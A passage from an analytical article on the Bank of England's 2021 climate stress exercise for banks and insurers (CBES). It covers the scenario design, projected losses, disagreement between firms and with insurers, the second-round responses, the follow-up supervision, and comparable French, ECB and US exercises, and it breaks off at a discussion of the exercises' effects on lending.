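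The severity of the scenarios was contested. The 2019 plan had described them as prudent, but the Grantham Research Institute (2020) at the London School of Economics, responding with colleagues from Imperial College London and Edinburgh, said they were based on central assumptions and that the exercise was "not strictly a stress test". It warned that a test without unlikely disasters could do harm by hiding weaknesses. It wanted the scenarios to include abrupt thresholds, as well as social and political changes far outside the central estimates.

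Using the 90th percentile partly answers this criticism. But extra heat is a poor substitute for the missing migration and conflict, because a war would ruin different borrowers from those who suffer in a heatwave.

Moving the climate forward made the scenarios hard to compare, because Late Action describes a mid-range outcome for 2050 and No Additional Action describes a worse-than-expected one for 2080. If a firm loses more under No Additional Action, part of the difference comes from the Bank's choice of date and percentile. Because the climate jumps on the first day, the scenario also leaves out the decades in which people would prepare. The Bank told firms to assume that the UK would maintain its flood defences but never improve them, so the standard of protection falls by 66% by the end of the scenario. The scenario is much more informative about how a late-century climate would affect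 today's banks than about how the country would reach that climate.

### Freezing balance sheets at the end of 2020

The Bank split the exercise into two parts. In the first, firms estimated their losses assuming their balance sheets stayed as they were at the end of 2020. In the second, they dropped that assumption and described how they would respond.

The exercise froze balance sheets, so every firm started from its actual loans and its losses indicated how much it would need to change. Nobody can predict with any confidence what a bank such as Barclays will be lending to in 2045, and a bank allowed to guess could have made its losses disappear by assuming that it would get out of coal in time.

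The exercise held each bank's balance sheet fixed for 30 years, which required some unusual rules. A loan with five years left to run at the start of the scenario still has five years left at the end, and the borrower never repays any of it. When a loan goes bad, the bank keeps it on the books as a bad loan and doesn't replace it, so the stock of healthy loans shrinks.

Suppose a bank has £100 million of loans and a tenth of the healthy ones fail in every five-year period. New bad loans total £10 million in the first period, £9 million in the second and £8.1 million in the third. The amount falls because fewer healthy loans are left, even though the climate and the economy haven't improved. The Bank of England warned in its guidance that this makes the method less useful for comparing periods within a scenario. It works better for comparing the same bank across scenarios, because they all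 have the same kind of distortion.

Economic growth was another difficulty, because thirty years of ordinary growth would make most borrowers so much richer that climate losses would barely show. Firms therefore had to remove that growth. If an industry's profits would normally grow by 2% a year but grew by only 1.5% in the scenario, this counted as a decline of 0.5% a year.

The Bank originally proposed a simpler test for banks, in which they would assess their starting balance sheet afresh at each five-year point and ignore earlier losses. In its 2019 plan, it argued that adding up losses over 30 years wasn't feasible, because firms would have to model their income and responses in detail to avoid projecting that an unrealistic share of their loans would go bad. In the final rules, it asked banks for cumulative losses anyway. The test for insurers stayed closer to the original proposal.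 They revalued their current assets and policies as if the future climate had arrived at once.

The Bank of England accepts that the fixed balance sheet probably raises the projected losses. The assumption is hardest to defend for general insurers, whose policies typically last a year. An insurer that sees flood claims rising can raise its prices at the next renewal, long before 2050. The fixed balance sheet is still a reasonable way to measure how much firms will have to adjust, but because the results are given in pounds, readers may mistake them for a forecast.

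The 2019 plan had included the trading book, which is the shares, bonds and other positions that a bank buys and sells in the short term. The Bank dropped it because these positions change so quickly that a snapshot from 2020 has little to do with the 2040s. This left more time for work on loans, but it also excluded any sudden fall in markets from the banks' results.

For the second part, firms chose from a menu of actions, such as lending less to an industry or charging more. They estimated how each action would change their losses and said when they would take it. They had to plan as if they were living through the scenario, without knowing what came next. The Bank also kept the option of a second round, in which firms could reconsider their plans in light of what other firms intended to do.

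### Studying borrowers one at a time

The Bank of England thought that applying an average loss to each industry would be a poor way for a bank to estimate its climate losses, because two companies in the same industry can have very different prospects. The guidance gives the example of electricity, where output recovers in the scenarios because wind and solar replace fossil fuels. The industry average therefore doesn't show how a coal plant would fare.

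The 2019 plan used the example of a company with coal and gas power stations in the UK and Poland. The lender or investor would first find out where the company operates and which parts of the scenario affect it, such as European carbon prices. It would then estimate the effect on the company's revenue, costs and assets, taking account of any credible plans to adapt. Finally, it would add up the results for all its companies and check them against the averages in the scenario.

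The Bank originally wanted this kind of analysis for 80% of each firm's corporate exposure, meaning its loans to companies and its investments in them. Banks objected, and their trade body, UK Finance, proposed closely studying the industries that matter most for reaching net zero and treating the rest more broadly.

The Bank of England accepted the tiers but defined them differently. Its *Update on the Bank’s approach to the Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2020) required each firm to study at least its 100 largest non-financial companies, its five largest financial ones and, in addition, the three largest in each of the industries most exposed to climate policy. By the launch, the minimum had become the 100 largest and most important companies, counting only exposures above £10 million. For the remaining companies, firms could group similar ones and extrapolate.

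The concession made the exercise manageable, but it also allowed errors to spread. The Bank of England found in 2022 that some banks had extrapolated shaky estimates for their biggest customers to many smaller customers.

Firms also had to decide whether their borrowers' climate plans were credible. They could count a plan only if the company had publicly committed to it, had started on it by the end of 2020 and was highly likely to finish it. Plans that depended on future research didn't qualify. This rule kept optimism out of the loss figures, but it meant firms had to treat a company with a serious plan for 2022 like one with no plan, though they could describe such plans separately.

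### Choosing models and answering questions

The CBES let firms choose how to turn the scenarios into losses, whereas a capital stress test relies partly on the Bank's own models. Firms could use their own climate data if it agreed with the Bank's warming levels and matched at least three benchmarks for variables such as temperature and rainfall. The Bank also expected less checking of the models than in its capital stress tests. Nobody had a proven method, and firms already used a variety of tools.

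This freedom made the exercise better for learning but worse for measurement. When several firms assessed the same corporate customers, the most cautious loss estimates averaged about ten times the least cautious. Prescribing a single model would have hidden that disagreement without settling who was right, but the disagreement does mean that the totals deserve little weight.

In addition to their figures, firms completed a long questionnaire about their methods, the gaps in their data and how they planned to improve. They also had to submit the relevant board papers and say what senior managers had challenged and what had changed as a result. Supervisors could use these answers to tell whether a board had taken part in the exercise or merely signed it off.

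The 2019 plan also proposed asking each firm which climate future it thought most likely, which one it thought its competitors expected, and which would do it the most damage. The Bank can't learn from loss estimates alone whether every firm expects a smooth transition. If they all do, a disorderly one could cause a much bigger shock to prices.

Several respondents to the consultation described lawsuits as a third kind of climate risk, alongside physical and transition risk. After the consultation, the Bank also added a separate exercise in which general insurers estimated their exposure to seven hypothetical court rulings, while other firms answered questions about this risk.

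The Bank also dropped a plan to have every firm calculate its "temperature alignment", the amount of global warming implied by the activities it finances. The Grantham Research Institute had called this "a major and welcome innovation" and wanted the Bank to consider publishing a score for the whole UK financial system. Other respondents thought the data and methods were too weak. The Bank agreed and asked firms only about their progress towards such a measure. This was probably wise, since firms differed widely even on ordinary loan losses.

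### Leaving out the pass mark

The 2019 plan ruled out a hurdle rate and a pass or fail result. The Bank also decided not to use the results to set capital requirements or to tie any required action to a firm's losses. It could still use them to inform supervision and wider policy. The Bank presented the CBES as a learning exercise in a field where expertise was "in its infancy".

A pass mark would have been hard to add in any case, because a bank's capital ratio depends on its income as well as its losses. The CBES did not collect detailed income projections, and projections covering 30 years would have been largely guesswork.

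Firms could choose their own models, so a pass mark would also have given any firm near the threshold a reason to pick the one that showed the lowest losses. The Bank of England found that insurers who adapted their models more carefully to the scenarios tended to report much higher losses, so a pass mark would probably have made the most careful insurers look the weakest.

Without one, firms had less to fear from answering honestly, but also less reason to put effort into their answers. The Bank applied pressure mainly through the questionnaire and its regular supervision of each firm, including the climate standards it had set in 2019.

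The Bank decided from the start to publish totals and ranges but not individual firms' losses, because the exercise was exploratory. Investors therefore could not use the CBES to compare banks, as they can with a capital stress test. The estimates were so rough that a ranking would mostly have reflected each firm's choice of model. But withholding individual results also protected firms from pressure by investors and customers.

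The Bank considered a partial exception in its December 2020 update, which raised the possibility of publishing measures of each firm's skill, such as how well it could analyse individual borrowers, while keeping the losses private. A firm could then have improved its standing by doing better analysis, even if that analysis revealed larger losses.

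## What banks and insurers projected and how they said they would respond

The banks and insurers in the CBES estimated that they could afford the move to a low-carbon economy. The Bank of England reported that climate losses would reduce their annual profits by around 10–15%, averaged across firms and scenarios. A bank whose profits fell by that much would still make a profit, so its capital would stay intact, but it would have less to pay out to shareholders and less to fall back on in a crisis.

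Woods (2022), who ran the Prudential Regulation Authority, called these losses "big numbers" in *Climate capital*, a speech on the day the results came out, but did not think they threatened the stability of the financial system. Woods still wanted people to take any good news "with a major pinch of salt", because the projections were very uncertain and firms with lower profits would be more vulnerable to whatever else went wrong.

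### When the losses arrive

Banks' projected credit losses, the money they lose when borrowers don't repay, were highest in the Late Action scenario, where climate risks added about £110 billion over the 30 years. Financial Reporter's *Climate delay could cost banks an extra £110bn, BoE stress tests show* puts the total at around £225 billion, so about half would have arisen without climate risks.

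| | Early Action | Late Action | No Additional Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks: extra credit losses over 30 years | about £85 billion | about £110 billion | about £60 billion |
| Insurers: fall in the value of investments by year 30 | 8% | 11% | 15% |

The £110 billion is the Bank of England's own figure. The other two amounts are calculated from its findings that climate losses were 30% higher in Late Action than in Early Action and that total losses in No Additional Action were just over 50% above normal.

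Around 40% of the £110 billion, or £44 billion, falls in the first five years of the transition, from 2031 to 2035. That is £8.8 billion a year between seven large banks, 2.4 times the rate of about £3.7 billion a year if the total were spread evenly over 30 years. If the even rate takes 10–15% of profits, the higher rate would take roughly a quarter to a third. It would also come during a recession, when profits are already low.

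The £8.8 billion figure is an annual average. Firms reported their projections only at five-year intervals, so the CBES does not show whether most of the £44 billion would fall in a single year. Supervisors look for that worst year in a capital stress test. However, the fixed balance sheet assumption tends to bring losses forward, so it probably exaggerates their clustering a little.

Most of the difference in banks' losses between the Early Action and Late Action scenarios comes from mortgages. When the government acts late and abruptly, unemployment rises and house prices fall, and even people with no connection to polluting industries stop paying their home loans. Losses on corporate loans were similar in total in the two scenarios, though much more concentrated in Late Action.

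Banks projected their heaviest losses on corporate lending in mining (which includes oil and gas extraction), manufacturing, transport, and wholesale and retail trade. In the two transition scenarios, they expected to lose an average of 35% of their lending to these industries over the 30 years, more than twice the rate for all corporate loans. The industries most exposed to climate policy made up around 14% of corporate lending but accounted for about a third of the losses.

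In Early Action, banks expected to lose about 36% of their lending on homes that have one of the two lowest energy ratings and cannot be improved, because owners would not be allowed to sell them. These homes account for less than 1% of mortgages. Other borrowers would face the cost of upgrades, which Bank staff estimated at around £75 billion for the participating banks' UK mortgage customers.

Woods called it misleading to compare the banks' results across the scenarios, because climate change is broadly under control by the end of the two transition scenarios, whereas in No Additional Action the damage keeps growing after the scenario stops. The banks' row of the table is therefore not good evidence that banks do best if governments do nothing.

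The scenarios rank differently in the insurers' row, mostly because insurers and banks measure losses differently. Banks in the CBES recorded a loss when a borrower failed. Insurers revalued their shares and bonds at market prices, which depend on the profits investors expect, so damage expected after 2050 lowers the price of a share in 2050. For a risk that builds slowly, the choice of measure can change which scenario looks worst.

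Life insurers, which hold most of the investments, would lose about £200 billion in the No Additional Action scenario. Around 90% of that would fall on policyholders or be absorbed by other features of the insurers' accounts. In a unit-linked fund, for example, the saver takes the gains and losses, so a fall in share prices reduces the saver's pension but leaves the insurer's capital almost unchanged. Passing losses on to policyholders is part of the reason life insurers look resilient in the CBES.

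UK general insurers projected that their average annual losses would rise by around 50% by the end of the No Additional Action scenario, mainly because of flooding. International general insurers projected a rise of around 70%, with stronger tropical cyclones in the United States as the biggest cause. In the UK, a tenth of postcode districts would account for two thirds of the rise in losses on household and other retail policies, and annual losses would grow by 548% in the worst-affected 5% of postcodes.

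The separate exercise on lawsuits produced less precise results. Policies that protect company directors were the most likely to pay out, particularly if courts ruled against firms for greenwashing, for breaching their duties to investors, or for financing polluters. The participating insurers had written about 8,500 of these policies. Cover for a large global company typically exceeds £100 million, although a single insurer usually takes on only £2 million to £7.5 million of it. Many insurers had never tried to add up their exposure to such lawsuits across their products. Several struggled to do so because what they would owe depended on the wording of individual contracts, which their systems could not search.

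### Different losses for the same borrowers

Around a fifth of the participating banks' most significant corporate exposures were to companies that also borrowed from another participant. This let the Bank of England compare what different banks expected to happen to the same company in the same scenario.

For each shared borrower, Bank staff found the lowest loss rate that any of its lenders had projected and applied it to all of those lenders. They then did the same with the highest rate. *Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)*, a presentation by Bank staff members Adeleye, Claus and Monclin-Evans, shows the resulting range alongside the other main results.

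| | Losses at the lowest estimates | Losses at the highest estimates | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Action | 0.21 × submitted losses | 2.31 × submitted losses | 11.0 |
| Late Action | 0.22 × submitted losses | 2.27 × submitted losses | 10.3 |

If the banks had submitted £100 million of losses on these companies in Early Action, the total would have been £21 million using the most optimistic lender's view of each company and £231 million using the most pessimistic.

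Banks' projections for individual companies differed by a factor of eleven, but when the Bank compared their total corporate loss rates, the highest was typically only about twice the lowest.

For example, suppose two banks each lend £100 million to an airline and £100 million to a steelmaker. The first expects to lose £2 million on the airline and £20 million on the steelmaker, and the second expects the reverse. Both report total losses of £22 million, so they seem to agree, but the totals match only because their differences on the two companies cancel out. If both banks used the lower estimate for each company, each would project losses of £4 million. If both used the higher estimate, each would project losses of £40 million.

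The banks loosely agreed on how much corporate lending would go bad, but they agreed very little on which companies' loans those would be. If some banks had been gloomier than others about everything, their totals would have differed much more. A rough total may be good enough for a supervisor, but it is close to useless for a bank deciding whether to renew a loan to the steelmaker, and the CBES was supposed to improve decisions like that.

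The rough agreement on totals also deserves some suspicion, because forecasters who share inputs and software tend to reach similar totals whether or not they are right. In its guidance, the Bank of England told every firm to use the same industry output paths for all but its largest borrowers. Many banks also bought their models from the same few outside companies.

There are reasons not to make too much of the elevenfold figure either. It comes from picking the most extreme estimates for each company, and no actual bank was the most optimistic or the most pessimistic about all of them. Some of the variation is also legitimate, because a bank whose loan is secured on a factory should expect to lose less than one with an unsecured loan to the same company.

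But much of the disagreement was about whether the borrower would carry out its plan to cut emissions, which a bank could in principle find out. Few banks had the facts they needed. They often didn't know where a company's sites were or how much its suppliers emitted, and they struggled even to assign large customers to the right industry. The exercise was meant to push banks to ask their customers, but it only partly succeeded. Working with an industry forum, the UK Centre for Greening Finance and Investment surveyed staff at 15 of the 18 participants. It found strong evidence that firms had become better at handling climate risk, but smaller effects on dialogue with clients and on data collection.

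### Staff corrections

Disagreement between firms can show that some of them are wrong, but not whether they all share an error. To check for shared errors, Bank of England staff reworked parts of the submissions, filling gaps and applying more careful methods.

- **Corporate loans in No Additional Action.** Correcting for some of the gaps in banks' models could raise losses by 40%.
- **Life insurers' investments in Late Action and No Additional Action.** Losses could be around 50% higher.
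- **UK general insurance in No Additional Action.** The increase in annual losses could be up to four times what firms submitted.

The last of these is the largest. Firms projected that annual losses would rise by about half. Four times that increase would be 200%, making annual losses three times today's level instead of one and a half times. This is an upper estimate because the staff used cautious assumptions. On the same assumptions, the premium needed to cover the risk rises by a third on average and almost fourfold in the worst-affected postcodes.

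Few banks looked at any physical hazard beyond inland floods and tropical cyclones. A large proportion of general insurers couldn't run their third-party models with the climate the Bank of England had specified, so they tested themselves against milder weather. The better insurers added hazards that those models left out, such as storm surges on the UK's west coast.

Many life insurers made a different mistake, leaving corporate debt out of their models. If a company is worth £100 million and owes £60 million, its shares are worth £40 million. If climate costs reduce the company's value by 10%, it still owes £60 million, so its shares fall to £30 million, a loss of 25%. A model that reduces the share price in line with the company's income would put the loss at 10%.

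The correction to corporate loans would raise banks' total losses in No Additional Action to around the level of Late Action. The headline finding that banks lose the most in Late Action therefore depends on a known gap in their models, and the banks had little confidence in their No Additional Action figures.

The true losses could be higher or lower than the published ones. The fixed balance sheet pushes the estimates up by an unknown amount, while large omissions push them down. Woods thought the most notable omission was trading losses, because sudden climate policy might hit market prices before it hit borrowers. His point was hard to dismiss because energy and commodity markets were then in turmoil after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

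### One plan for three futures

The second part of the exercise asked firms how they would respond as each scenario unfolded. They mostly submitted the climate plans they had already published, with little change across the three scenarios.

The plans were sensible enough. Banks said they would lend much less to oil and gas extraction, petroleum manufacturing and mining. In the transition scenarios, they would lend more for renewable energy, vehicle batteries and construction, and offer cheaper mortgages on efficient homes. Life insurers expected smaller changes because they preferred pressing companies to improve over selling their shares. They also found it harder to quantify new investments. Some worried that if everyone bought green assets at once, prices would climb too high.

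In the No Additional Action scenario, banks planned to cut lending to roughly the same industries as in the other two scenarios, and their cuts were, if anything, slightly larger. The main difference was that they saw fewer new opportunities. This response is questionable because fossil fuels remain in demand in that scenario, so a bank might well keep lending to oil companies, or at least withdraw more slowly.

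Every participant had a public target of net zero for the emissions it finances, one by 2040 and the rest by 2050. A firm might honestly intend to meet its target whatever governments did. It would also have been embarrassing to tell a supervisor otherwise, even in a hypothetical exercise with no penalties. The Bank of England offered a more charitable explanation for the shallow answers, that firms found it hard to plan without knowing the exact form climate policy would take. All three explanations may be partly true, and the submissions don't show how much each contributed. The submissions reliably record what firms had promised by 2021, but they are weak evidence of how firms would behave in a world 3.3°C warmer.

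Reading the plans together was still worthwhile because it showed the Bank a risk that it couldn't have seen in any single submission and that no individual bank had much reason to consider. Each bank's decision to lend less to fossil fuel companies looks prudent by itself. But if all of them do it before there is enough clean energy to replace what those companies supply, energy becomes scarce and expensive, which harms the banks' other borrowers and, through them, the banks. Woods compared the possible effect to the high energy prices of 2022.

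### Banks counted on insurance that insurers planned to withdraw

The Bank of England included both banks and insurers so it could compare their assumptions about each other. Those assumptions did not fully match on flood damage.

Most banks assumed that insurance would cover part of the physical damage to the companies they lend to, and that most mortgaged homes would stay insured. But general insurers planned to raise prices in line with the risk and to stop covering some properties. They can do this at each annual renewal, while a mortgage may have decades to run. Insurers estimated that around 7% of the UK households they currently cover could be left without insurance in the No Additional Action scenario, because no one would insure the property or the owner couldn't afford the premium.

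Adeleye and colleagues shorten this to 7% of UK households, which is a slightly different claim. According to Flood Re's *Insurance Penetration holding in 2025, with 80% of households insured* (2025), tenants are much less likely than homeowners to have home insurance. If the insurers' estimate held across the whole market, 5% to 6% of all households would lose cover.

Banks and insurers differed less on mortgaged homes than the contrast suggests. In its guidance, the Bank had told banks to assume that insurance cover would fall from 95% of homes to 90% by the end of the scenario. If 7% of the insured homes lose their cover, the figure falls from 95% to about 88%, which is two percentage points lower, a modest difference for a forecast of this kind.

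The Bank also wrote part of the insurers' withdrawal into the scenario. Flood Re, which published the survey, is a joint scheme of the government and the insurance industry that subsidises flood cover for the homes at highest risk. By law it ends in 2039. Under the rules for No Additional Action, insurers would then refuse to cover the homes that had relied on it, along with others that had become too risky. So the 7% partly results from the Bank's instructions.

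The mismatch was more serious in three other respects, the first of which was geography. Banks and insurers identified similar but not identical areas as high-risk, and the Bank of England thought this might be partly because banks had assumed that so many homes would still be insured. A tenth of postcode areas produce 45% of the mortgage losses, so it matters a great deal where the uninsured homes are. A bank could have the right national average and still badly underestimate its losses in a flood-prone part of Yorkshire.

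Banks were asked to consider that homes might become uninsurable, but the guidance excluded commercial property, and the Bank published no estimate of how many businesses would lose their cover. Insurers may also have underestimated the flooding. If claims rise by anywhere near the staff's upper estimate, insurers would withdraw from many more homes, and the banks' assumption of 90% would be much too high.

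Families would feel the effects first. A household that loses its insurance may be unable to get a new mortgage, which would leave it on its existing lender's standard variable rate, which is usually higher. Banks also planned to reduce new lending on exposed properties, making those homes harder to sell and lowering their value further. The economic scenario left out this feedback because the Bank had fixed the path of house prices before it knew what banks and insurers would do.

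Two of the Bank's staff, Banks and Erçevik (2026), have since modelled the problem by combining flood risk for individual postcodes with data on 6.85 million mortgages. They assumed that people stop buying insurance when it costs more than a certain share of their income. In their model, if Flood Re has ended and emissions are very high, the share of mortgage holders without insurance rises from 5% today to between 6.8% and 10.2% in 2050. In a year with a flood that had only a 1% chance of happening, insurers revise their view of the risk and the share reaches 15.7%, or about 1.39 million households.

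Banks and Erçevik consider this close to what insurers said in 2021. It is a little lower, since the insurers' answer implies that about 12% of homes would be uninsured. Two quite different methods gave similar results, which makes the 7% one of the more reliable numbers from the CBES.

The same model suggests that the effect on banks would be small. Average house prices fall by 1–3%, or 3–5% after the severe flood, compared with 28% in the 2025 capital stress test. Most UK mortgages are for less than 70% of the home's value, so a bank can usually recover its money even if the price drops. But in the severe case, up to 18% of mortgaged homes lose more than 10% of their value, and almost 3% lose more than 30%. The model covers only flooding and leaves out wider damage to the economy, so it may understate the risk to banks. If its results are right, the gap between banks and insurers mainly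 threatens the people caught in it and small lenders with many customers in the same area.

### What firms changed in the second round

In a first round, each firm has to guess what the others will do, and their guesses may conflict. A bank might plan to stop lending to a mining company, assuming that another bank will step in, but that assumption is false if every bank plans the same thing. The Bank of England ran a second round partly to put this problem to the firms. In its press notice on the results, the Bank of England (2022) explained that the round was partly meant to gauge how participants reacted to their initial responses.

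The Bank of England (2022) launched the round on 9 February and gave firms until 31 March. All the original participants took part. They had only a small number of questions to answer and did not have to revise their loss projections. The Bank asked them to:

- assume that competitors were taking similar actions, and explain how this would affect their own;
- assume that losses were double their central estimate;
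- describe new business opportunities in more detail, without supposing that they would get there first;
- explain how they judged whether a borrower's net zero plan was credible;
- say whether vulnerable households would need continued public support to get financial services.

The first assumption produced the most useful answers. Banks recognised that withdrawing credit from smaller borrowers might bankrupt them if no other lender was available. The cuts would therefore have to fall mostly on large companies, which can sell bonds or find other investors. A few banks suggested limiting how much a client could borrow instead of dropping the client altogether. Firms also accepted that green lending would be less profitable if everyone competed for it.

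The doubling of losses had less effect. Firms said they would carry out their plans faster, but the total amount they wanted to withdraw from carbon-intensive industries stayed broadly the same. General insurers said they would buy more reinsurance (insurance for insurers) and raise premiums further. The Bank of England pointed out that moving faster could add to the losses a bank was trying to avoid, because faster cuts in lending could push its own borrowers into default.

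Banks and insurers largely agreed on public support, and looked to the state to bear much of the risk they planned to shed. Both wanted more investment in flood defences and favoured keeping some form of publicly supported flood reinsurance after 2039. They also wanted it to cover homes built after 2009, which Flood Re excludes to avoid encouraging building on flood plains.

The second round exposed a flaw in the first-round plans that firms had not noticed or had not mentioned, but it did much less to fix the plans. Few firms specified how they would adapt if everyone tried to leave an industry at once, and the Bank found some of the answers incoherent. Some banks also couldn't show that they systematically used what they knew about borrowers' climate plans, for example in their credit models.

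The loss figures exclude the feedback that firms described, because firms did not revise their projections. If banks' collective withdrawal would bankrupt small companies, some of those bankruptcies belong in the banks' loan losses, but the published total of £110 billion leaves them out. The Bank also did not ask banks to recalculate their mortgage losses using the withdrawal of cover that insurers had reported a few months earlier, although it published both sets of results in the same document.

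## What followed an exercise with no pass mark and no capital charge

When the Bank of England announced the CBES in December 2019, Mark Carney, then its governor, predicted that it would make finance react more readily to climate change and to governments' climate policies. Bischof, Giese and colleagues (2025) quote that prediction at the start of *Transparency and Real Effects of Climate Stress Tests for Banks*, which examines whether such exercises change what banks do. The CBES carried no penalty for a bad result, so any change had to come from what firms learned or from pressure that supervisors applied in other ways. These two causes are hard to tell apart because most supervisors who ran such exercises used both.

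### Feedback, but no second exercise

In October 2022, five months after the results, the head of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) wrote to the chief executives of banks and insurers. The letter, *Thematic feedback on the PRA’s supervision of climate-related financial risk* (Woods, 2022), covered the CBES and the PRA's 2019 climate expectations (SS3/19), which firms were supposed to have met by the end of 2021. Firms had made the most progress on governance. Most had put a named senior manager in charge of climate risk, and some had tied part of that person's pay to it. Their scenario analysis was much weaker, and in general "not sufficiently well developed to support effective decision-making". Only a few firms used it to think about future revenue, and many could not say what their own scenario exercises were for.

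Under the letter, a firm that had made too little progress could still expect the PRA to demand a roadmap, and supervisors could take further steps if they thought it necessary. Every firm also had to be able to explain how its capital covered any material climate risk, and some were already holding capital for that purpose. So although the CBES led to no capital charge, a bank's climate analysis could affect its capital through ordinary supervision. But Woods warned that an exercise that assumes a fixed balance sheet over decades might be the wrong tool for working out how much capital to hold.

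The Bank of England (2023) took up that problem in a report on climate risk and capital the following March. It distinguished "capability gaps", where firms lack the data or models to measure a risk, from "regime gaps", where the capital rules would not capture the risk even if firms measured it well. Supervisors usually calibrate those rules with past data and look about a year ahead, which suits risks with a history. Because of both gaps, the Bank could not be sure that banks and insurers held enough capital for future climate losses. It changed no policy, saw too little reason to lengthen the rules' horizon, and made better measurement by firms its short-term priority. It also said it would not launch another joint climate exercise "in the near-term", to give firms time to act on the feedback.

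The Bank of England has not repeated the CBES since 2021. Its web page *Climate-scenario analysis and stress testing*, last updated in September 2025, lists no later exercise. At that time, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was still considering how to bring climate risk into its stress tests. The Bank's annual climate disclosure, published in June 2026, also mentions only the 2021 exercise (Bank of England, 2026).

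The Bank has instead done smaller exercises with shorter horizons. In 2025 it collected data from UK banks and found that they could face climate-related credit losses over the coming years, especially if energy and carbon prices rose sharply. Its staff also estimated that if investors suddenly repriced shares and bonds to reflect climate risk, the fall could be comparable to those in recent episodes of market stress. That estimate partly covers trading losses, which the CBES excluded. The Bank now says it wants scenario analysis to be useful for decisions "rather than a purely exploratory exercise".

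Some dispute that only the method has changed. According to BusinessGreen's *Bank of England insists climate risk still 'part of our remits'*, former staff have alleged that the Bank gave climate and nature risks a lower priority, which the Bank denies.

### Did firms get better at it?

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA Climate Change Adaptation Report 2025* (2025) repeats the October 2022 verdict on scenario analysis almost word for word. Firms' capabilities had "evolved and matured", as some firms' methods showed, but were generally still not good enough to support business decisions. Many firms still could not say what their exercises were for.

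Read literally, this means that more than two years of feedback had achieved little. But the wording is so close to the earlier letter that the PRA may have been restating old findings. Both verdicts also cover banks and insurers of all sizes, most of which never took part in the CBES, so the participants may have improved more than the rest. Nobody can check this properly without a second exercise. In 2021 the most pessimistic estimates for shared borrowers were about eleven times the most optimistic. If the Bank had put the same question to the same banks three years later, it would know whether the gap had narrowed.

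In December 2025 the PRA replaced SS3/19 with a new supervisory statement, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS5/25* (2025). Firms had asked for more clarity, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS25/25* (2025) explains the changes the PRA made after 59 responses to a consultation. No respondent disputed the case for regulatory action. The PRA gave firms six months to compare their practices with the new expectations and draw up a plan, but they did not have to close the gaps in that time. Since June 2026 supervisors have been able to ask for those plans.

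Two of the changes bear directly on the design of the CBES. For long horizons, firms may now rely more on narrative scenarios and less on precise figures, a considerable retreat from asking banks for cumulative losses in pounds out to 2050. The PRA also relaxed its treatment of missing data, which Woods in 2022 had wanted firms to fill with conservative assumptions. Firms can now use any appropriate stand-in as long as they understand its limitations, and they no longer have to quantify the uncertainty. This better reflects what the data can support, but it also makes it easier for a firm to settle on a comfortable answer.

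According to the latest assessment, in the June 2026 disclosure, some firms have strengthened their capabilities, progress has been uneven and all firms have more to do. Woods wrote roughly the same in 2022. The standard has risen since then, so firms may have improved despite the similar wording, but the published record doesn't show by how much.

### The French, European and US exercises

Three other supervisors ran exercises with much in common with the CBES. None set a pass mark.

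| | French pilot | European Central Bank (ECB) test | Federal Reserve pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2020 to April 2021 | 2022 | 2023, with results in May 2024 |
| Participants | 9 banking groups and 15 insurance groups | 104 banks, of which 41 modelled their losses in full | 6 banks |
| Horizon | 30 years | Up to 3 years in some scenarios, 30 in others | 1 year for physical risk, 10 for transition risk |
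| Effect on capital | None | None directly | None |

The French groups in the exercise accounted for 85% of the banking sector's total balance sheet and 75% of the insurance sector's, according to Carbone 4's *Climate Stress Tests*. Bank of France deputy governor Denis Beau said the exercise aimed to stimulate thought and get firms to manage climate risk better. Insurance Journal's *French Regulator Urges Insurers, Banks to Speed Climate Change Response* (2021) reports that the supervisor planned no specific follow-up action. The French Banking Federation said the results showed that the banks were resilient and had relatively modest exposures to industries such as mining and oil.

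The ECB's test was a little more like an exam because it graded the banks. Alvarez & Marsal's *ECB Climate Stress Test 2022 Results* (2022), a consultancy's summary, reports that one bank out of 104 scored green, 36 yellow, 53 amber and 14 red. Among the 41 that modelled their losses in full, 70% were amber and 25% red. These banks projected short-term losses of about €70 billion, compared with €308 billion of credit losses in the ordinary capital stress test. The capital test includes a severe recession, so the two amounts measure different things, but people looking for reassurance would still find it in the comparison.

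The ECB did not directly change banks' capital requirements in response to the results that year, but it followed up more than the French supervisor did. It used the results in its annual review of each bank's risks, sent every participant individual feedback, and gave banks until the end of 2024 to meet its climate expectations, Sustainable Investor's *ECB climate stress tests find bank practices lacking* reports. It could also fine a bank for each day the bank breached a supervisory requirement, and in November 2025 it used that power against a bank that had failed to meet its expectations on climate risk.

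The US pilot came closest to being purely a learning exercise. The Federal Reserve ran it with Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo, and ruled out capital and supervisory consequences. One part tested home and commercial property loans against a physical shock within a single year, and the other covered the transition to a low-carbon economy. CREFC's *Fed Summarizes Bank Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2024) notes that the published summary gave no details about individual banks.

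The six banks had as much trouble with method as the British ones. The Federal Reserve's *Pilot CSA Exercise Insights* attributes the large differences between their approaches mainly to their business models, views on risk, access to data, and earlier participation in climate exercises abroad. The role of earlier participation is modest evidence that banks carry lessons from one exercise to the next, at least about how to do the work.

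Findings elsewhere were similar. In 2022 the NGFS and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, surveyed scenario exercises in 36 jurisdictions. Most found that the financial system as a whole could absorb the losses, with heavier damage in a few industries. The two bodies warned that the loss estimates were probably too low, partly because many exercises left out how firms' reactions can worsen the damage.

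### Whether banks changed their disclosure and lending

Four studies of the European exercises compare how tested and untested banks changed over the same period. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference between them is the effect of the test. That assumption is doubtful because supervisors tested mainly the largest banks, which also faced the most pressure over climate from investors and from other regulation.

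The clearest effect is on disclosure. Bischof and colleagues studied the 230 largest listed European banks from 2017 to 2022. Of these banks, 55 took part in at least one climate test. They scored each bank's annual publications against 35 items that the ECB wants banks to disclose, such as whether climate affects how the bank calculates credit risk. The average tested bank reported about 12 more items than before, an increase of 160% and twice the increase at untested banks.

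Only about half of the tested banks changed more than banks that had never been tested. The banks that responded tended to have a motive already, such as a board committee on environmental matters, analysts who asked about climate on earnings calls, or a loan book with a lot of climate risk.

The timing also makes it harder to claim that banks learned from the exercise. The study counts UK banks as tested from 2019, when the Bank of England published its plan, but the CBES didn't start until June 2021. Some of the change in UK disclosure therefore happened before the banks had done the exercise. They may have been preparing for it, or trying to look ready.

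Evidence on lending is less consistent:

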